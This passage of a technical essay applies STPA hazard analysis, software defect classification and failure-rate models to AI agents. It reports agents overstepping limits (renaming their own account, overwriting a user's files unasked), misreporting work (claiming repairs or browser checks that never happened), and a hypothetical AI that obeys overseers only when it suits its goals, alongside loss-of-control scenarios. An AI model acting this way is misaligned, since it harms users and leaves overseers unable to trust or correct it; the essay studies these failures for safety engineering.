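4. **Identify loss scenarios.** They ask why a controller would issue an unsafe command, and why a safe command might not be carried out properly.

The third step uses four kinds of unsafe control action. Leveson and Thomas illustrate them with an airliner's automatic brakes:

| Kind | Example |
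|---|---|
| Not given when needed | the controller doesn't brake after landing |
| Given when unsafe | it brakes during a normal takeoff |
| Too early, too late or out of order | it starts braking too long after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | it releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Braking too weakly, or on one side only, belongs to the second kind. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds provably complete. That may be true for any single command, but analysts can still miss a command or a situation in which one could be dangerous.

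An entry in this table must describe the actual situation, not what the controller believes. "Brakes during takeoff" is correct, while "brakes because it believes the aircraft is landing" mixes in a cause. The belief belongs to step 4, where analysts look for process models that don't match reality. A process model can be wrong because feedback is false, arrives late or never arrives, because nobody designed any feedback, or because the controller misreads or ignores correct feedback. For example, a wheel's measured speed can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working, and the brake controller may then treat the aircraft as stopped.

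STPA is a worst-case method. Analysts record an unsafe command even if a safeguard should catch it, and they don't estimate how likely it is. They therefore don't need failure rates or the assumption that safeguards fail independently, which causes a lot of trouble in fault trees. But they also can't tell from the results which of several equally serious problems is most likely.

### The renamed account as a control problem

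In the renamed-account run, the employer could lose an accurate staff directory and the work itself. The corresponding hazards are that the directory lists someone under a false name, and that the job has stalled without the knowledge of anyone who could restart it.

The control structure has three levels. The harness, at the top, gives the agent its task and then prompts it to continue. The agent, in the middle, sends clicks and text to the chat server, which holds the directory and delivers messages. The server returns web pages, including message headers, to the agent, and the agent returns written replies to the harness.

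Two of the agent's commands are enough to show how step 3 works:

| Kind | Change a user record | Ask Alex for the repository's address |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | no hazard, because the task never requires it | happened: Alex never received the question |
| Given when unsafe | happened: the agent renamed its own account | happened: the question went to Mike Chen |
| Too early, too late or out of order | adds nothing, because no moment in this task would make the change safe | possible: asking Alex only when too little time remains to finish |
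| Stopped too soon or held too long | doesn't apply to a single change | doesn't apply to a single message |

The misdirected message appears twice because sending it to Mike and not sending it to Alex are separate problems. Blocking the message to Mike would not have got the question to Alex.

Step 4 explains the long wait. The agent's process model, as far as its text reveals one, included the belief that Alex had been asked, when only Mike had been. Given that belief, it made sense to wait rather than ask again.

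The agent must have misread or ignored the message header. It received no feedback explicitly warning of the mismatch, so its false belief went uncorrected. A notice such as "Sent to Mike Chen; you have not messaged Alex Turner" would have provided that feedback, although the agent could have ignored the notice too.

The harness made the fourth kind of error. It kept issuing its command, the prompt to continue, even though the agent's near-identical replies were feedback that the run had stalled.

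Step 4 helps less with the renaming, because the log doesn't record what the agent believed at the time. However, step 3 already provides the constraint that the agent must not change user records during this task.

An analyst could plausibly have found the renaming in advance. Listing what an administrator's login allows would soon lead to "change a user record", and the analyst could then ask when that would be unsafe. Still, the right entries are easy to find when one already knows how the run ended. For investigations after the fact, Leveson has a companion method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory).

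### What the method has found in AI systems

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three systems: a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement-learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. None is an agent in the sense used here, although the insulin system acts without a person approving each dose.

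They found that the third step needed little change. The first needed more because it had to cover losses of privacy, creativity and diversity as well as injury. They also added a type of loss scenario in which a system's capabilities change through retraining or new uses and outgrow its safeguards. In the sepsis case, an audit of the model alone could show acceptable accuracy, even though a doctor who misunderstood the alert might still make the wrong diagnosis.

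*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines a hypothetical research agent working inside an AI company. The analysis aims to prevent leaks of confidential code and follows one of 18 hazards through all four steps of STPA. In one loss scenario, a safety team detects a problem but delays shutting the agent down, because the company wants the research finished and the team lacks the authority to insist on a shutdown. In another, the harness orders a reset of the agent's memory, a bug prevents the reset from completing, and the harness never checks whether it worked. In both this second scenario and the message to Mike Chen, a controller assumes that its command had the intended effect.

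*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, December 2025) lists more general causes for systems in which a person is the controller and the AI is part of the controlled process. A person with a wrong process model may overestimate the AI and give it a job it can't do, or underestimate it and rely on safeguards designed for a weaker system. People may also know that they should switch a system off but leave it on because their organization depends on it.

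Barrett and colleagues tried the list on one imagined case, an intelligence agency's agent that flags possible bomb threats in chat messages, and found that many of the entries applied. The researchers left systems with several interacting agents, or with an AI as the controller, for future work. Their list therefore covers how people control a tool-using agent, but not how the agent controls its tools.

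In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues modeled a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally. The control structure had three controllers (a safety team, a software engineer and the agent), with the company's code as the main controlled process. The researchers derived about 250 loss scenarios from seven commands and grouped them into roughly 30 general types.

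The clearest finding is that a safety team may correctly order a shutdown after the agent has already done the damage, either because the warning reached the team late or because the company's procedure for deciding was slow. This can happen even when every component works as designed. A test of the agent alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because much of it lies in the company's procedures.

A language model drafted the loss scenarios, and another instance grouped them. Carlucci and colleagues checked the drafts and warn that this kind of help can skew which scenarios analysts consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools, with the language model as one of the controllers. The hazards it identifies include a model call that nobody logs and a report that goes out before anyone has resolved its errors.

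### Whether STPA finds more than other methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, including fault trees and failure-mode analysis, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more, with less time and money. But they developed STPA, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations without giving the data. The comparisons also concern conventional systems.

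None of the four AI studies establishes whether STPA finds hazards that another method would miss. Mylius found that STPA identified causes missing from an earlier sketch of a safety argument for the same scenario, but the sketch was not meant to be complete. Mylius also accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. Barrett and colleagues say they made no comparison. Rismani and colleagues checked their hazards against published research and expert opinion, which can show that the hazards are sensible but not that another method would have missed them.

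Carlucci and colleagues came closest to comparing the methods, because they ran STPA alongside two others. One, which checks a system's written plans for gaps, showed that the public documents name someone who can expand an AI's internal deployment before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to restrict it. The other, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is used to trace harm that builds up from ordinary variation in how people and machines work. It drew attention to what happens when a company upgrades its model but leaves its monitoring tuned to the old one. Because the methods address different questions, the study is good evidence for combining them but provides little evidence about which finds more. Carlucci and colleagues ruled out fault trees and failure-mode analysis by argument, without trying them.

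None of the four studies checked its hazards against later incidents. The closest thing to such a check is a pilot at Google, cited by Mylius, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an ordinary software service. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but Google made that judgment in hindsight and about a system without an agent.

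It is also unclear how much the results depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different people using the same documents would draw different control structures and find different hazards. Rismani and colleagues recommend having several analysts work separately and compare their lists, but none of the four studies reports how well such lists agree. The method takes some skill. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a project whose participants only had to map the system, because the full analysis was too complex.

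### An agent that can issue almost any command

In Step 3, the analyst examines the commands one at a time, so someone has to list them. That is possible for a brake controller, but an agent with a shell has no fixed list of commands, just as it has no fixed list of failure modes.

Leveson and Thomas generally handle complexity by starting with broad commands. For a pilot, the analyst can begin with "climb" instead of listing every switch and lever. Carlucci and colleagues did the same when they treated "execute shell commands" as a single command, but this made their result broad too. The main unsafe form they found was that the agent runs commands beyond the scope of its task, which is correct but which most engineers would have known before the analysis.

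Another option is to reduce what the agent can do. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves calendar conflicts with just three tools: one lists events, one changes an event and one sends an email. A user books an appointment at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, and the agent reschedules a work meeting to make room, then emails the user's colleagues and mentions the reason. No tool malfunctions, and each tool call would be harmless in other circumstances.

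Doshi and colleagues adapted the steps of STPA to derive requirements and turned these into rules on tool calls. One rule prevents an email from containing details that are private to someone other than the recipient. Another requires the agent to notify every attendee after it changes an event. Software outside the agent would check each call before it ran. In a formal model of the system, an automatic search quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. The search covered only model runs of limited length, and the researchers had not yet built the checking software. The rules also depend on correct labels for what is private.

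They chose a narrow agent deliberately because they think it is hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. For many agents with a shell, I expect a middle course to work, in which the analyst lists the resources the agent can affect instead of the commands it can run. The same few resources, such as files, user accounts, outgoing messages and payments, matter whichever command the agent uses to reach them. The analyst can then ask the four questions about an action such as "change a user account". This only helps if the agent's permissions limit it to the listed resources.

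### A process model that nobody wrote down

A brake controller's process model is written in its code, whereas a language model's picture of its surroundings, if it has one, is spread across numbers that nobody can read. *RL-STPA* (2026) similarly argues that engineers have to reinterpret the steps of STPA for systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the control policy is learned.

Engineers have used STPA on human controllers from the start, even though a pilot's reasoning, like an AI agent's, can't be observed directly. Leveson and Thomas stress that the control structure isn't a simulation and often contains components, such as people, for which no executable model exists. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes what analysts examine instead: missing, late or unclear information, inaccurate mental models, and mistakes in procedures or instructions.

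This works because analysts mostly use the process model to decide what information the controller needs. A brake controller responsible for preventing skids must detect when the aircraft is skidding, so it needs the wheel speeds. Similarly, an agent responsible for asking Alex needs a reliable report of who received each message, so that it can tell whether Alex has been asked. An engineer can derive that requirement without a theory of how the agent represents Alex.

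The method also doesn't require some of the distinctions that are hardest to make about agents. Leveson and Thomas put misreading feedback and ignoring it under one heading. In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, misreading feedback would probably be an error of understanding and ignoring it an error of observation, but a log often can't show which one occurred.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people has limits. They note that humans and AIs are both opaque and capable of deception, but that AIs may differ in speed and in how widely a deception can spread. Airlines can rely on decades of experience with what pilots tend to misunderstand, and pilots change slowly, whereas a developer may replace an agent's model several times a year, and the new model may misread different things. A list of the feedback an agent needs should therefore need less revision after such an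 update than a list of its likely false beliefs.

### Controller and controlled at once

People control an agent, and the agent controls tools. It is normal in STPA for a controller to be controlled by another. Aircraft automation, for example, receives commands from the crew and sends commands to the brakes. In Carlucci and colleagues' model, both the engineer and the agent have this double role.

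The control structure is harder to draw when roles change. Rismani and colleagues note that the sepsis alert is advice if doctors are free to ignore it, but effectively controls them if the hospital requires them to follow it. They recommend drawing a separate structure for each context. An analyst of AI agents could do the same for a person who reads each action before approving it in the morning but approves them all without reading by the afternoon.

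Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about who controls whom usually matter little. If an analyst wrongly draws a command as feedback, they won't consider in step 3 what happens when the command is late, but they will consider in step 4 what happens when the feedback is late. This doesn't help if the arrow is missing from the diagram. Rismani and colleagues add that the terms control and feedback describe collaboration and social influence poorly. Two agents that work out a plan together, with neither in charge, would be awkward to represent.

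A more serious problem is that an agent can write much of the feedback its overseers receive. A wheel can't influence what its speed sensor reports, but a coding agent writes both the code and the explanation of it. Carlucci and colleagues expect that reading the explanation first will make even a careful reviewer judge the code less independently, as seeing another reviewer's verdict would. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to mislead. HyperAgent's false report that it had repaired Matplotlib was also feedback from a controlled process, and the planner had no other source of feedback.

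STPA can accommodate this problem because analysts already ask how feedback could be wrong and, for security, how an adversary could alter it. In Leveson and Thomas's examples, the adversary interferes with the system's signals, whereas here the controlled process itself might alter the feedback. Overseers still need the usual remedy, which is at least one source of feedback that the agent doesn't write, such as the harness's record of executed commands.

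Barrett and colleagues also consider an AI that models the people controlling it and complies only when their commands suit its goals. Analysts can include this case because a control structure doesn't assume obedience, but they may not find a constraint that works. Barrett and colleagues argue that the analysis would still be useful because it could show designers that they are about to build something they can't control. They leave open whether the method can describe every way of losing control of very advanced AI.

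### Delay, instability and observability

STPA's control loops come from control engineering, which also has a mathematical theory of how such loops fail. People often use the theory's terms to describe agents that get stuck or repeat themselves. Some of these uses are exact, and others are only comparisons.

Delay is the easiest to apply literally, because it only requires measuring time. In the public documents that Carlucci and colleagues used, human review comes around 30 minutes after an interaction ends, where a time is specified at all. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 180 actions in that time. The remedy is to shorten the delay, slow the agent down or hold back its riskier actions until someone has reviewed them.

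Delay can also make a sensible controller unstable. Suppose an agent manages the number of servers behind a website. Let x_t be the number of surplus servers at step t, and suppose the agent removes a fraction k of the surplus it sees. If its information is current, then

x_{t+1} = x_t − k x_t

and with k = 1 the surplus disappears in one step. If its information is one step old, then

x_{t+1} = x_t − k x_{t−1}

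and the same agent never settles. Starting from a surplus of 1, the values run 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and so on forever. With k above 1 the swings grow, and with k between 0 and 1 they die out. An engineer could fix this agent by having it make smaller corrections or wait to see the effect of each one. Leveson and Thomas would file the problem under flawed process models, because the agent is wrong about how quickly the servers respond.

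A coding agent may make an edit that breaks a second test, reverse it, break the first test again and repeat the cycle. This looks like the same oscillation, but the feedback may be immediate, and there is no quantity to correct by a smaller amount. Calling the loop "unstable" doesn't identify the remedy, because the two tests may conflict or the agent may have lost track of what it already tried.

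The state of the renamed-account run hardly changed over 81 turns, so the run wasn't unstable. It was closer to what engineers call an equilibrium, a state that a system stays in unless something disturbs it. A thermostat is supposed to reach an equilibrium, but this agent had reached the wrong one. Nothing inside the loop was going to move it, so the disturbance had to come from outside, for example from a time limit.

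The self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured is an intermediate case. It is positive feedback in the ordinary engineering sense, because errors lead to more errors. But researchers have no general equation for it, so they can't calculate in advance how many errors a run can contain before it can no longer recover.

In control theory, a system is observable if its outputs over time are enough to work out its internal state. A linear system with n state variables, where x_{t+1} = A x_t and the output is y_t = C x_t, is observable exactly when the matrix made by stacking C, CA, …, CA^{n−1} has rank n. If two different states always produce the same outputs, no controller can tell them apart, however intelligent it is.

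That idea applies directly to an agent's tools. Suppose an agent orders a payment and receives no reply. The request may have been lost, or the payment may still be pending, and the agent cannot tell which. A more capable model would face the same uncertainty, but a tool that reports the status of each payment would remove it.

The term "observable" is looser when people say that a model's reasoning isn't observable, because nobody has written equations linking a model's internal state to its trace. Without those equations, engineers have no matrix whose rank they could check, so they can't calculate how much more of the trace an overseer would have to see.

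## Software defect categories

STPA can help engineers find problems before a system runs, but software teams also have to deal with bug reports afterwards. Programmers usually sort bugs by what they changed to fix them, or by whether they recur when the program is rerun. Both methods work badly for some agent bugs, because the fix may be a change to a model's training, and the same input can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

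### Defects defined by their fixes

IBM researchers developed orthogonal defect classification (ODC) to learn from defects while a product was still in development. A manager could simply ask programmers where in the process each defect arose, but Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992), in *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, treat the answers as opinions rather than measurements. In ODC, people record more factual attributes of each defect:

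- The defect type is what the fix changed. The programmer who makes the fix picks one of eight types and notes whether something was missing or incorrect.
- The trigger is the condition that let the defect surface, such as a heavy workload.
- The impact is the effect on the customer, such as poor performance or difficult installation.

The eight types cover ordinary bugs in agent software well. Most of the examples below come from *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, and the "function" example comes from *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Neither study used ODC, so the type given for each example is only a plausible reading of the fix.

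| Defect type | What the fix changes | Example from agent software |
|---|---|---|
| Function | a significant capability, which requires a design change | a harness had no protection against infinite loops |
| Interface | how components call one another | a program passed arguments that a search database didn't support |
| Checking | validation of data before use | a tool built web links from identifiers it hadn't validated |
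| Assignment | a few lines, such as a starting value | a model's configuration contained wrong file paths |
| Algorithm | a procedure, without a design change | a counter reported the wrong number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) |
| Timing/serialization | management of shared resources | parallel responses came out jumbled |
| Build/package/merge | versions and packaging | a required library didn't work with the user's version of Python |
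| Documentation | manuals and notes | the instructions gave a wrong command |

"Orthogonal" means that the classes don't overlap and that the attributes carry separate information. For example, a missing check might surface under a heavy workload or only on new hardware. A defect's type helps managers judge the development process, while its trigger helps them judge the testing. In one IBM project, function defects grew to almost half of all defects by the final test period, which suggested reviewing the design again rather than testing harder. In another case, records showed that boundary conditions were the main trigger for memory-corruption bugs in an operating system. Many engineers had believed the main trigger was timing, which triggered only 12.4% of the bugs. Inspecting the code was therefore a better use of effort than testing on more kinds of hardware.

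Researchers still use ODC. For example, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) uses it to compare defects in code written by people and by AI. But the scheme assumes that a defect is something in the code that a fix changes, so a defect without a fix has no type.

### Bugs that come back and bugs that vanish

The other classic division comes from Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Tandem Computers, which built fault-tolerant computers. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985), a "Bohrbug" is a bug that causes the same failure on every retry. It is named after Niels Bohr's model of the atom because it is solid. A "Heisenbug" goes away on a retry and can also disappear when someone tries to study it, a loose reference to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

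Gray conjectured that testing and months of use remove most Bohrbugs. The bugs that remain depend on rare conditions, such as a brief device failure, a lack of storage, or two processes acting in an unlucky order (a race condition). If the program restarts from a clean state, conditions will be slightly different and it will probably work.

To test this, Gray examined error logs from several dozen systems' spoolers, which manage queues of print jobs. When one process detected a fault, it stopped and a partner process retried the operation. Only 1 of 132 software faults recurred on the retry. The count excludes faults that no process detected, such as unnoticed wrong results.

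In Gray's division, Bohrbugs are simple to debug. A programmer reruns the failing input to confirm the bug, changes the code, and reruns the input to confirm the fix.

### What agent bug reports contain

Researchers published several large studies of agent bugs in 2026, and most of the bugs they found would be familiar to any programmer.

Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, read 4,341 posts and pieces of code from programming forums and the code-sharing site GitHub, and kept 1,268 for analysis. Logic bugs were the most common type, at 22.6% of bugs on the forum Stack Overflow and 30.2% on GitHub. Problems with libraries and configuration came next. The researchers list five types as unique to agents, which seems too many. One of them, the "reference bug", often means that a program imports something its library has moved or removed, which happens in all kinds of software.

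The clearest new types on their list are parsing bugs, where the harness can't read the model's output, and model bugs, where a developer asks a model for something it can't do. Together they accounted for 9.5% of bugs on Stack Overflow and 2.8% on GitHub. Prompting bugs, which also have no close equivalent in older software, made up about another 6% on each site.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* sampled 385 of 13,602 closed bug reports and accepted code changes from 40 projects, preserving the mix of project types, and sorted the faults into 34 types. The largest of the four main groups was infrastructure, with 155 faults, of which 72 involved dependencies and the software environment. The published counts for the four groups add up to only 370, so the shares are approximate. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats, at 28.0%, and changes in the libraries a project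 depends on, at 21.9%.

Even software written for agents has mostly ordinary bugs. In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) collected 3,282 bug reports from 279 projects that offer tools to agents through MCP. They grouped similar reports automatically and found that only 407, or 12%, concerned the protocol's own functions. They sorted these by hand into five broad categories, and practitioners confirmed in a survey that all five occur. The study covers only faults in the tool providers' code, so it can't measure how often the models were at fault.

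Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, compared 397 failure records from research papers with 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub. An episode is a single failure, so one bug report can contain several. They attributed 51.7% of the GitHub episodes to the agent's behavior, 47.5% to outside conditions, and ten episodes to a mixture of the two. The agent's share would be lower in a sample of all bugs, because they removed ordinary defects that didn't involve agent behavior.

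Failures of external tools and interfaces made up 26.3% of the GitHub episodes but 2.8% of the literature records, while planning failures made up 0.7% of the episodes and 8.1% of the records. Li and colleagues warn that these differences may reflect what each source makes visible rather than how often agents fail in each way. A broken tool usually produces an error message that a user can paste into a bug report, while a bad plan may produce only a disappointing answer.

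Logic, configuration, dependency, concurrency and documentation bugs carry over unchanged from ordinary software. The new categories mostly concern text that passes into or out of a model, including badly specified prompts, output in the wrong format and conversations longer than the model's input limit.

The new categories are probably more common than these samples suggest, because researchers tend to select bugs that fit the older schemes. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* discarded reports that nobody could reproduce. *SelfHeal* (2026), a study of how developers fixed 930 agent bugs, dropped Stack Overflow posts without a known solution. All 409 bugs in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) had been fixed. These choices are sensible because a fix is often the best evidence of a cause, but they tend to exclude failures that occur once in twenty runs and that nobody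 knows how to repair.

### Bugs at the boundary of model and harness

Chen and colleagues searched every issue, fixed or not, that users had opened by April 2026 in four projects: the coding agents Codex (OpenAI) and Gemini-CLI (Google), and LangChain and CrewAI, which developers use to build their own agents. Filters reduced the 32,373 issues to 3,037 bug reports that involved a model call and had attracted enough discussion. Two of the researchers then spent about 150 hours each labeling the reports. They found 255 bugs (8.4%) that appeared only when the model responded in a particular way and the harness handled the response badly, which they call "agent-reactive" bugs.

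In one CrewAI report, the model called a tool for asking a coworker a question but left out the coworker's name. The harness substituted an empty value, the tool's code failed on it, and the user saw a raw Python error. The model should have supplied the name, and the harness should have checked for it.

The table shows what the model did in all 255 cases, the usual symptom, and how developers responded. In the remaining cases, developers took no clear position or didn't reply.

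| What the model did | Reports | Most common symptom | Developers changed the harness | Developers blamed the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignored an instruction | 67 | silent error (54) | 11 | 22 |
| gave a tool an unexpected value | 62 | crash or retry loop (19 each) | 22 | 5 |
| broke the expected message format | 49 | crash (21) | 18 | 5 |
| took a valid action that the harness couldn't manage | 23 | crash (13) | 2 | 0 |
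| claimed something false | 20 | silent error (18) | 1 | 5 |
| returned an empty response | 12 | error message (5) | 1 | 1 |
| overfilled its input | 11 | crash (6) | 2 | 1 |
| used a tool or argument name that doesn't exist | 11 | crash (6) | 5 | 0 |

A silent error is a wrong result without a warning. It was the most common symptom overall, with 108 reports. For example, Codex said it had run a series of checks in a web browser, although it had no access to the browser tools and the harness had no record of the calls.

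The same behavior can cause different symptoms in different harnesses. When a model gave a tool an unexpected value, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases, because it usually passed the underlying error straight on. Gemini-CLI often returned the error to the model for another attempt, and 13 of its 29 cases became retry loops. In CrewAI, 5 of 7 cases ended with a raw error message. Sorting these reports by symptom would therefore reveal more about the harnesses than about the models.

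Some of the 255 bugs are familiar software defects, though they look new. In one Gemini-CLI report, the model wrote a description of a code change, and the description contained backticks (`). The harness passed it to the command line, which treated the text between the backticks as a command and dropped it from the description. Programmers have made the same mistake for decades with text typed by people, and the remedy is the same.

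### Where the fix belongs

Other cases are harder to assign to a defect category. One user complained that Codex overwrote their changes to a file without asking, and suggested that the harness record each file's version and check it before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level." In another report, Codex said it was continuing to work when its turn had already ended. A user asked for a notice whenever a run stops unexpectedly, but a developer said there was little to do except improve the model through training.

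Both sides have a reasonable case. A version check could protect the file whichever model the user chose, and users wouldn't have to wait for a new model. Better training might prevent many similar behaviors, including ones nobody has written a check for, but it may only make them rarer. In both reports, a harness safeguard would probably be worth having even if the model improved, as long as it didn't block too much legitimate work.

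People also tend to propose changes they can make themselves. Users can submit code for an open-source harness but can't retrain OpenAI's models. LangChain's developers can't retrain the models people use with their software either. OpenAI and Google, however, control both the model and the harness of their coding agents.

In 168 of the 255 reports, users submitted a change to the harness or placed at least some of the blame on it. They blamed only the model in 7. Developers accepted a change to the harness in 62 cases and attributed 39 to the model. In 116 cases they took part without settling where the fix belonged, and in 38 they didn't take part at all. Chen and colleagues counted only 19 direct disagreements, in which users pointed to the harness and developers to the model, far fewer than the cases left undecided.

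This is a serious problem for ODC, because a defect's type depends on its fix. Only the 62 bugs (24%) with an accepted harness change could clearly receive a type. The file-overwriting bug would be a "checking" defect if developers added a version check, or a "function" defect if they redesigned how the agent and the user share files. If OpenAI retrained the model instead, the bug would have no type, although the user would have had the same experience.

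Ordinary bugs can also have several possible fixes, but Chillarege and colleagues assumed that the choices were few and that the fix would show which stage of development needed attention. Retraining a model doesn't correspond to any stage in IBM's process. A team could add a "model" defect type, but it would cover everything from ignored instructions to invented test results. It would also give little guidance, for the same reason that dependability engineers can't locate the fault behind a model's bad decision.

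ODC's triggers are more useful here because a team can identify them before anyone has found a fix. The first column of the table above is close to a list of triggers. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* also studies triggering conditions, including configurations and input patterns, and whether the conditions that expose bugs in one framework also expose bugs in others. A team could record the trigger and symptom immediately and add the location of the fix once someone has decided on it.

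Allowing a failure to have more than one location also helps. Li and colleagues note that a failed tool call can come from an argument the agent invented, from a tool that is offline, or from a malformed reply that the agent failed to check. They label a case as mixed only if both sides contributed materially or the evidence doesn't favor one. That may be why they found just ten mixed episodes on GitHub, though their sample was also different. Many of Chen and colleagues' cases would need a mixed label, because a change on either side could have prevented the failure.

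The renamed-account run fits the newer scheme only partly. The 81 messages about waiting count as a retry loop, and the message to Mike Chen was a silent error. However, Mike's name was a valid value for the recipient, so the nearest trigger is "ignored an instruction", which leaves out what was odd about the message. None of these errors has an ODC type yet, because nobody has fixed them. If someone fixed the waiting by adding a limit, it would probably count as a missing "function" or "checking" defect.

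### Tests that pass and then fail

Programmers call a test "flaky" if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. According to *AgentAssay* (2026), 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects are flaky. Programmers normally treat flakiness as a defect to eliminate, but an agent's output can vary even when everything works as intended, so *AgentAssay* proposes tests that allow for variation. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, add that several answers to the same request may be acceptable, and that a developer who sees one failure often can't tell whether it came from a real defect, chance or the environment.

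An agent's failure on a given task is therefore a frequency rather than a yes-or-no fact. If an agent fails a task 10% of the time, ten tests in a row will still all pass 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Rerunning a failed test until it passes, a common way to deal with flaky tests, would hide the problem.

Fixes are also harder to confirm. Suppose an agent fails 6 of 20 runs, a developer rewrites the prompt, and the agent then fails 2 of 20. If the new prompt made no difference, chance alone would still produce an improvement at least this large about 12% of the time. Even a real improvement may only make the failure rarer, and the old rate could return with a longer conversation or a new model.

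For bugs at the boundary, it helps to separate two quantities:

failure rate = r × h

Here r is how often the model produces the troublesome behavior, and h is how often the harness mishandles that behavior when it occurs. Suppose the model in the CrewAI example omits the coworker's name in 4% of runs and the tool fails every time the name is missing. The failure rate is 4% × 1 = 4%. A clearer prompt might lower r to 1%, and a harness that caught the missing name could reduce h to zero.

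A developer can test the second repair conclusively. Chen and colleagues recommend saving the model response that exposed a bug, so that developers can replay it without waiting for the model to produce it again. If the harness always handles a given response the same way, its part of the problem is an ordinary Bohrbug, so the old code will always fail on the saved response and the repaired code will always handle it.

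This works when the harness can recognize the bad response. In one LangChain fix, developers removed a stray label that the model often put in front of a database query, and they could confirm the repair with a single saved response. In another, they added a reminder about the required format to the prompt, and they would have needed many runs to measure its effect. When a model ignores an instruction but writes fluent, well-formed text, the harness often can't detect the error, and changing the prompt or the model may be the only option.

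### Whether a sampled failure is a Heisenbug

Agent software has some of what Gray called Heisenbugs, such as the timing bug in the first table, which depended on how parallel responses overlapped. Failures that come from the model's sampling resemble Heisenbugs because they can disappear on a second attempt, but they don't belong in the same category.

Gray's bugs have a definite cause that the observer can't see. If a crash happens only when two processes act in a certain order, a programmer who recreates that order will reproduce the crash. Finding the hidden condition also suggests a repair, such as making one process wait for the other.

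A language model usually picks each piece of text at random, using probabilities it calculates from its input. Someone who recorded the random numbers and reproduced the calculation exactly could replay a failure, so in a narrow sense these failures have a hidden, definite cause too. But knowing the random numbers wouldn't help developers repair the agent, because new ones would produce the failure just as often. They need to change the probability of the wrong action, which stays the same as long as the model and its input do. The failure rate is therefore repeatable, although which runs fail will vary.

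Some agent failures are too consistent to resemble Heisenbugs. Most models in the cockpit tests, for example, failed the electrical-fire tasks every time. Hägele and colleagues divide error into consistent and varying parts, which describes this range of failures better than Gray's two classes do.

Studying an agent can also make a failure disappear, as with a Heisenbug. A developer who adds "explain each step" to the prompt changes the model's input, which may change its behavior. Logging the run in the harness avoids this, as long as the log stays out of the model's input.

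Gray's remedy, a retry from a clean state, can still work. Gemini-CLI's harness, for example, repeats a request when the model returns an empty response. But something has to detect the failure first, and 42% of the bugs that Chen and colleagues found were silent. Agents also often retry with the failed attempt still in their history, so those retries don't start from a clean state. In another Gemini-CLI report, the model tried to replace text that didn't exist in a file, read the file again and kept making the same mistake until it reached a limit or the user stopped it.

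## Failure rates and error probabilities

An agent's failure rate can change during a run, under different working conditions, and from one version to the next. Reliability engineers have models of how machines fail as they age and as people repair them. Specialists in human error have a formula for the effect of working conditions.

### Hazard rates and survival curves

A survival curve S(t) gives the probability that something is still working at time t. The hazard rate is its chance of failing in the next moment, given that it hasn't failed so far. (This has nothing to do with a "hazard" in STPA.) If the hazard rate is a constant λ, then

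S(t) = e^(−λt)

and the thing has a half-life of ln 2 / λ, like a radioactive atom.

How the hazard rate changes with age can suggest why units fail. It falls when a batch contains defective units that break early, so manufacturers often run new electronics for a while before selling them. It stays constant when failures come from events unrelated to age, such as nails in the road, so replacing a sound tire with a new one doesn't help. It rises when parts wear out, so airlines replace them on a schedule.

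Whether an agent's failure rate rises or falls during a run affects how to organize a long job. If it rises, splitting the job into several fresh runs should help. If it falls, a run that has survived its first hour is worth continuing, because restarting would bring back the higher early failure rate.

### From a constant rate to a falling one

Most of the evidence comes from METR, a research organization that times people on a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to agents. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's data record whether each run succeeded but not when it went wrong, so any "hazard rate" calculated from them is a chance of failing per minute of human work, inferred from tasks of different lengths.

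In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (May 2025), Ord found that a constant failure rate explained METR's results on 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable parameters instead of one. This may be because a task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. At a constant failure rate, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 70% of one-hour tasks completes 49% of two-hour tasks.

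A constant failure rate also implies that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. People fitted the pattern less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would give them a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

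In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) fitted the same kind of data with a Weibull curve, which allows the rate to change:

S(t) = exp[−(t/s)^κ]

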